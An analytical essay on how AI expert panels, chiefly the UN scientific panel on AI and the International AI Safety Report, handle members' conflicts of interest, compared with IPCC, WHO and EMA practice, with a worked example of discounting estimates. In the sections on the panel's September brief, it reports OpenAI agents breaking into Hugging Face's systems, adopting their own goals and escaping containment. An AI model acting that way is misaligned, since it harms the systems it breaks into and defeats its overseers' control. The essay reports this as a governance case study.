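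### From declaration to exclusion

The mildest way to deal with experts' interests is to ask for a formal declaration of the jobs, holdings and funding that could affect their judgement, without restricting anyone. A committee can go further by reviewing the declarations and deciding which interests matter. It may then ask an expert to step aside from one topic (recusal), let the expert advise without voting, or keep the expert off the panel. Organisers who collect numerical estimates could also let everyone take part but give some people's estimates less weight. A slightly lower weight is milder than recusal, but a weight of zero excludes the expert's estimate from the result.

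Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) report in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) keeps its authors' declarations of interests confidential and has a standing committee review them. The IPCC treats a strongly held opinion as bias rather than a conflict of interest if the person doesn't stand to gain from it. It deals with bias by choosing author teams with a mix of perspectives. This distinction is useful for AI. A professor who expects AI to cause human extinction but has no money or job at stake has no conflict in the IPCC's sense, and the remedy is to put a skeptic on the same team.

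The World Health Organization discloses its experts' interests before meetings and reports. Its staff can let an expert with an interest take part, exclude them from part of a meeting, or turn them away.

The WHO's cancer agency, IARC, makes the fullest use of the non-voting role. An expert who has important knowledge but also a serious conflict of interest can attend as an "invited specialist", who joins the discussion but doesn't write about the cancer data or help decide whether a substance causes cancer. When IARC assessed the weedkiller glyphosate in 2015, it restricted people with ties on both sides. Its invited specialist drew a part-time salary from an environmental campaign group, and an observer attended for Monsanto, the manufacturer.

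The European Medicines Agency publishes each expert's declaration in a searchable database. It bars drug company employees from its committees and sets lesser restrictions based on the expert's interest and role. For example, an expert may be allowed to discuss a medicine but not to vote on it.

None of these four bodies gives an affiliated expert a partial vote. Some risk analysts weight experts' estimates using a method Roger Cooke developed, but they base the weights on how well the experts answer test questions with known answers, not on who employs them.

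The European Union excludes some experts from its scientific panel on AI because of their interests, and requires the rest to disclose theirs. On 1 June 2026 the European Commission announced the panel's 60 members, who support enforcement of the AI Act and must each publish a declaration of interests, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. Under a regulation in the Official Journal of the European Union (2025), they should be independent of any company that provides AI systems or general-purpose models. They must also declare relevant circumstances of close family members and update their declarations whenever their own circumstances change. These strict rules make sense because a company's employee on this panel could end up helping to enforce the law against that company, whereas a panel that only summarises research has less need to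 exclude people.

### The UN panel's rules

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is of that second kind. Its 40 members assess existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI but don't make rules. Oweke writes in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the governments that negotiated the panel's terms widely agreed it needed protection from big technology companies.

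The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), resolution A/RES/79/325, required every candidate to provide "full disclosure of all conflicts of interest" when nominated, and those appointed must keep disclosing them. These conflicts could include financial, professional and personal interests that may affect impartiality or independence. An earlier draft, which the United Nations (2025) circulated that June, only encouraged disclosure, although it explicitly mentioned potential and perceived conflicts as well as actual ones.

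The final text is binding, but it doesn't say who should read the disclosures, whether anyone should publish them, or what should happen to a member with a serious conflict. It is stricter about money given to the panel, and calls for contributions to be made public "in the interest of full transparency". Oweke points out that governments set the conflict of interest policy at the IPCC, whereas the UN panel's own leaders have to write its procedures. People with interests to declare are therefore helping to decide how the panel will handle them.

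The General Assembly allowed at most two members with the same affiliation. This stops any one company from filling the panel with its staff, but the resolution doesn't limit the total number of members who work for AI companies.

Four of the 40 members hold their primary posts at US technology companies. According to the panel's *Panel Members* page, Girmaw Abebe Tadesse leads a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya, Joëlle Barral leads research at Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel is a research director at Meta, and Silvio Savarese is chief scientist at Salesforce. That count leaves out other members with company ties. Andrei Neznamov is a managing director at Sberbank, a Russian bank that develops language models. Román Orús is chief science officer of Multiverse Computing, which he co-founded, and Tuka Alhanai is a founding partner of an AI services firm. Bengio, one of the two co-chairs, is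 co-president of LawZero, which receives funding from people with views about AI risk.

Panel members can also have loyalties to governments. When the General Assembly appointed the panel in February 2026, Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest involving an expert nominated by Russia, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

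### Donors named, members' interests unpublished

In March 2026, UN Secretary-General Guterres told the new members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI that "conflict-of-interest safeguards" would help keep their advice impartial and trusted (*Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*). According to the panel's *Preliminary Report* (2026), issued in July, every member has promised not to take instructions from any government or other source. But this promise doesn't deal with the usual problem, which is that a researcher who owns shares in a company can favour it without being told to.

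The report acknowledges support from the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund. Tucker and colleagues, writing that month, objected that it did not give the amounts or conditions of this support and included no declarations of individual members' interests. They said this was not evidence of capture. They wanted the panel to publish full declarations and set up a standing committee with recusal rules.

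Their complaint is fair, and the panel could answer most of it with little effort, since the members have already had to disclose their interests to the UN. Tucker and colleagues disclosed their own interests in a few lines, noting that one of them, Virginia Dignum, had served on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel, and that their publisher, Tech Policy Press, had received money from the Omidyar Network.

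They also wanted a firewall between the panel's scientific work and its secretariat, which they said sat within the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET), a body with its own policy mandate. Oweke, who represented developing countries in the UN's AI negotiations, says instead that governments didn't want ODET to provide the secretariat and sought to draw on a wider group of UN agencies. According to the panel's FAQ page, ODET and its head, Amandeep Gill, coordinate the secretariat. It also includes people from two other UN agencies, ITU and UNESCO, so governments got some of the breadth they wanted.

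The UN does not review or approve the panel's findings, according to the same page. The *Preliminary Report* says that three editors from the United Nations University answer to the panel on content. ODET staff handle coordination, fundraising and communications. This arrangement partly protects the findings from institutional influence, though the office that raises the panel's money also has an interest in how governments receive its reports.

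### A brief about OpenAI

On 21 September 2026 the panel released its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. It concerns the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems, and it shows how difficult a recusal rule would be to apply. Microsoft has invested heavily in OpenAI, so a Microsoft employee might want a lenient report. Google DeepMind and Meta compete with OpenAI, so their employees might welcome criticism of it, but not of training methods that every company uses.

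Bengio also has an interest in the subject. LawZero is trying to build an alternative to AI agents, and in the panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, he said the incident raised serious questions about how companies train agents. Recusing him would have deprived the panel of one of its leading experts, but the panel could have let him contribute and had someone without a rival project approve the final wording.

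In October three of the July critics, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), argued in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the panel had blamed the model for a failure of corporate oversight and had neglected legal liability. This is slightly unfair, because the press release says the immediate lesson is that basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked. But the panel does call the agents' adoption of their own goals the more serious concern. A skeptic such as LeCun might think this exaggerates the danger, while Tucker and colleagues think it excuses the company. Either side could blame members' interests, but to check, they would need to know what those interests were and who had disagreed.

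Four days after the brief appeared, Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged conflicts of interest. Some such ties were already public. Tallinn, for example, has given money to LawZero and led Anthropic's first funding round. Readers shouldn't have to learn of the connection from a newspaper, even though it isn't obvious that an investor in Anthropic would gain from a brief that questions how companies train agents.

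The panel's members page gives short biographies but doesn't list members' shares, grants or consulting work. Governments can ask for more disclosure at their next meeting on AI, which UN ODET's *Global Cooperation on AI Governance* lists for 3 and 4 May 2027 in New York. The General Assembly may also reconsider the panel's terms of reference in the session that begins later that year.

### The International AI Safety Report

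Bengio also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, which the British government commissioned after the 2023 AI Safety Summit. The 2026 edition lists his affiliations as the Université de Montréal, LawZero and Mila, the research institute he founded (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Mila also provides some of the secretariat, alongside Britain's AI Security Institute. The named writers come mostly from universities and non-profits, and none is listed under a frontier AI company. Two writers, including one of the two lead writers, are listed only as "Independent", so the list doesn't show who employed them before or whether they have paying clients.

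Readers learn much less from an affiliation than from a declaration of interests. The list of senior advisers gives Hinton's affiliation as the University of Toronto, but omits that he was an investor in Cohere, at least until 2023, and that he became an adviser to CuspAI. Cohere was one of the companies that reviewed the draft. There is no sign that these ties affected Hinton's advice, but someone relying on the list wouldn't know to ask whether they had.

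The report lists 18 industry reviewers by company, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, without naming the employees who read the draft. The reviewers could comment, but the writers decided which changes to make, so the reviewers' role was similar to that of IARC's invited specialists. This seems a good way to use what companies know without giving them control. It would be better still if readers could see the comments. The IPCC publishes its reviewers' comments with the authors' replies, so readers can find out whether an oil company asked for a change and got it.

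A longer list of informal reviewers gives only names. One of them is James Manyika, a senior executive at Google. Many readers will recognise him, but a legislator might not.

The report does better on the mix of opinions. Kapoor was one of its writers, and Narayanan and Dietterich were senior advisers, although all three have criticised how others discuss or measure extinction risk. The British government's notice *International AI Safety Report: expert advisory panel and principles and procedures* (2024) allows the authors to note dissenting views when differences remain, so readers can see a disagreement even if they know nothing about anyone's finances.

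Bengio chairs or co-chairs both assessments, and two other members of the UN panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers to the *International AI Safety Report*. The UN panel's *Preliminary Report* also cites an update to that report. If the two assessments agree about a danger, their agreement should count for somewhat less than two independent opinions.

### Half weight or two results?

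To see what numerical discounting would do, suppose a panel of ten estimates the probability of a catastrophe. Five members work for AI companies and give estimates of 1, 2, 2, 5 and 10 per cent. The other five give 2, 5, 10, 20 and 40 per cent. The table shows how the panel's combined estimate depends on the weight given to the company staff's estimates.

| Weight of each company employee | Mean | Median |
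|---|---|---|
| Same as everyone else | 9.7% | 5% |
| Half | 11.6% | 5% |
| None | 15.4% | 10% |

The case for giving the views of AI companies' employees half weight is that interests often shifted experts' conclusions in medicine and finance, and it would be odd to assume that these employees are immune. Equal weight is also a choice that needs to be justified. Half weight allows for the effect of interests while still using what the employees know.

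However, giving biased estimates less weight doesn't correct them. Suppose the employees reported half of what they would have estimated without their jobs. Doubling their figures would correct this and bring the mean to 11.7 per cent. Half weight happens to give almost the same result, 11.6 per cent. But suppose instead that they doubled their figures because talk of danger makes the company's models sound powerful. Halving the figures would correct this and bring the mean down to 8.7 per cent, whereas half weight would still raise it. A panel that doesn't know whether an interest raises or lowers estimates could easily make its result worse.

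The panel would also have to decide whose interests count. If the people who gave 20 and 40 per cent worked for non-profits that depend on donors who fear AI, a critic could demand half weight for them as well. The mean would then be 8.8 per cent, lower than if the panel had discounted no one. So whether the panel treats a grant like a salary can determine whether discounting raises or lowers the mean.

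The choice of weight could also determine policy. A government that had promised to act on any risk above 10 per cent would do nothing if the employees' figures had full weight, but would have to act if their weight were below nine tenths. Nobody has evidence precise enough to distinguish a weight of nine tenths from full weight. By choosing the weight, a panel forbidden by its mandate to prescribe policy would in effect be making the decision. Members who knew their figures would count for less could also exaggerate them to compensate.

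It would be better for the panel to report both means, 9.7 per cent for all ten members and 15.4 per cent for the five without company jobs. Readers could then see how much the employees' answers affect the result and apply whatever discount they thought right. When the two results are close, as the 5 per cent medians for industry and academia were in Grace's survey, discounting for affiliation makes little difference to the typical estimate. Readers would need to find out the reason for a large gap.

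Reporting both results has drawbacks. Campaigners will quote whichever figure suits them, and in a group of five a gap may come from one person. Without the member who said 40 per cent, the outsiders' mean would be about 9 per cent instead of 15.4. Publishing all ten estimates without names would show this, though colleagues might still guess who gave the highest. The panel should also decide how to group its members before anyone sees the figures, so that it can't choose the grouping that gives the answer it prefers.

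Panels mostly publish text, which can't be weighted like numerical estimates. The UN panel's brief on OpenAI, for example, gives no probability of a severe loss of control. But a panel can apply the same idea to a written finding by asking whether the members without relevant interests would have agreed to it on their own. The UN panel said that its *Preliminary Report* represented a broad consensus and that it didn't expect any member to endorse every point. Readers can't tell from this whether company employees and academics objected to different points. A short note on each disputed finding could show this without naming anyone.

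### Evidence that companies produce

A panel could exclude every company employee and still depend on companies for its facts. The UN panel warned in July that developers carry out many safety assessments of their own systems. Tucker and colleagues replied that the panel's own claims about AI's abilities relied heavily on evidence from those developers or people close to them, and that the panel hadn't explained how it corrected for this.

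Panels should be as suspicious of a company's evidence as they are of its employees, but they should handle the two differently. An employee's judgement is hard to check, so a panel has to limit the employee's role. Outsiders can often examine a company's test method or repeat the test, so a panel should ask whether they have confirmed the result and what the company could have influenced. Excluding all company evidence would be a mistake, because often only the company has the records. The *International AI Safety Report*, for example, relies partly on companies' own security analyses for its account of how attackers use AI.

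The amount of suspicion should depend on the claim. The UN panel's *Preliminary Report* cites OpenAI's announcement of a $110 billion funding round, and OpenAI is a good source on how much money it has raised, though it would be a much weaker one on whether its products are safe. The report also cites an article by Sberbank's developers about their own language model. Readers would have to compare the references with the list of members to notice that a Sberbank executive sits on the panel. The overlap may be entirely innocent, but labeling the article "produced by the developer" would save readers that work.

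Labels can't reveal the tests that a company chose not to publish. Medicine has partly solved this problem by requiring researchers to register trials before they begin, so that others can notice when results are missing. A scientific panel could ask AI companies to list all the safety tests they had run on a model, including those with embarrassing results. It can't make them answer, but it could report which ones refused.

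Panels can also report results both combined and separately for company and outside studies. Suppose eight company studies find that a safeguard stops 95 per cent of attacks on average, while four outside studies find that it stops 75 per cent. Reporting only the overall average of 88 per cent would hide a disagreement that matters to anyone relying on the safeguard.

The UN panel's September brief drew on disclosures from both OpenAI and Hugging Face and on an independent investigation by METR, which together are better evidence than a single company's word. OpenAI had reason to play down its failure to contain the agents, while Hugging Face, as the victim, had reason to reveal it. Readers can therefore be fairly confident about what the agents did where the two companies' accounts agree. Explanations of why it happened deserve more caution because, as Tucker and colleagues rightly point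 out, a company may prefer a story about a startlingly clever machine to one about its own poor security.
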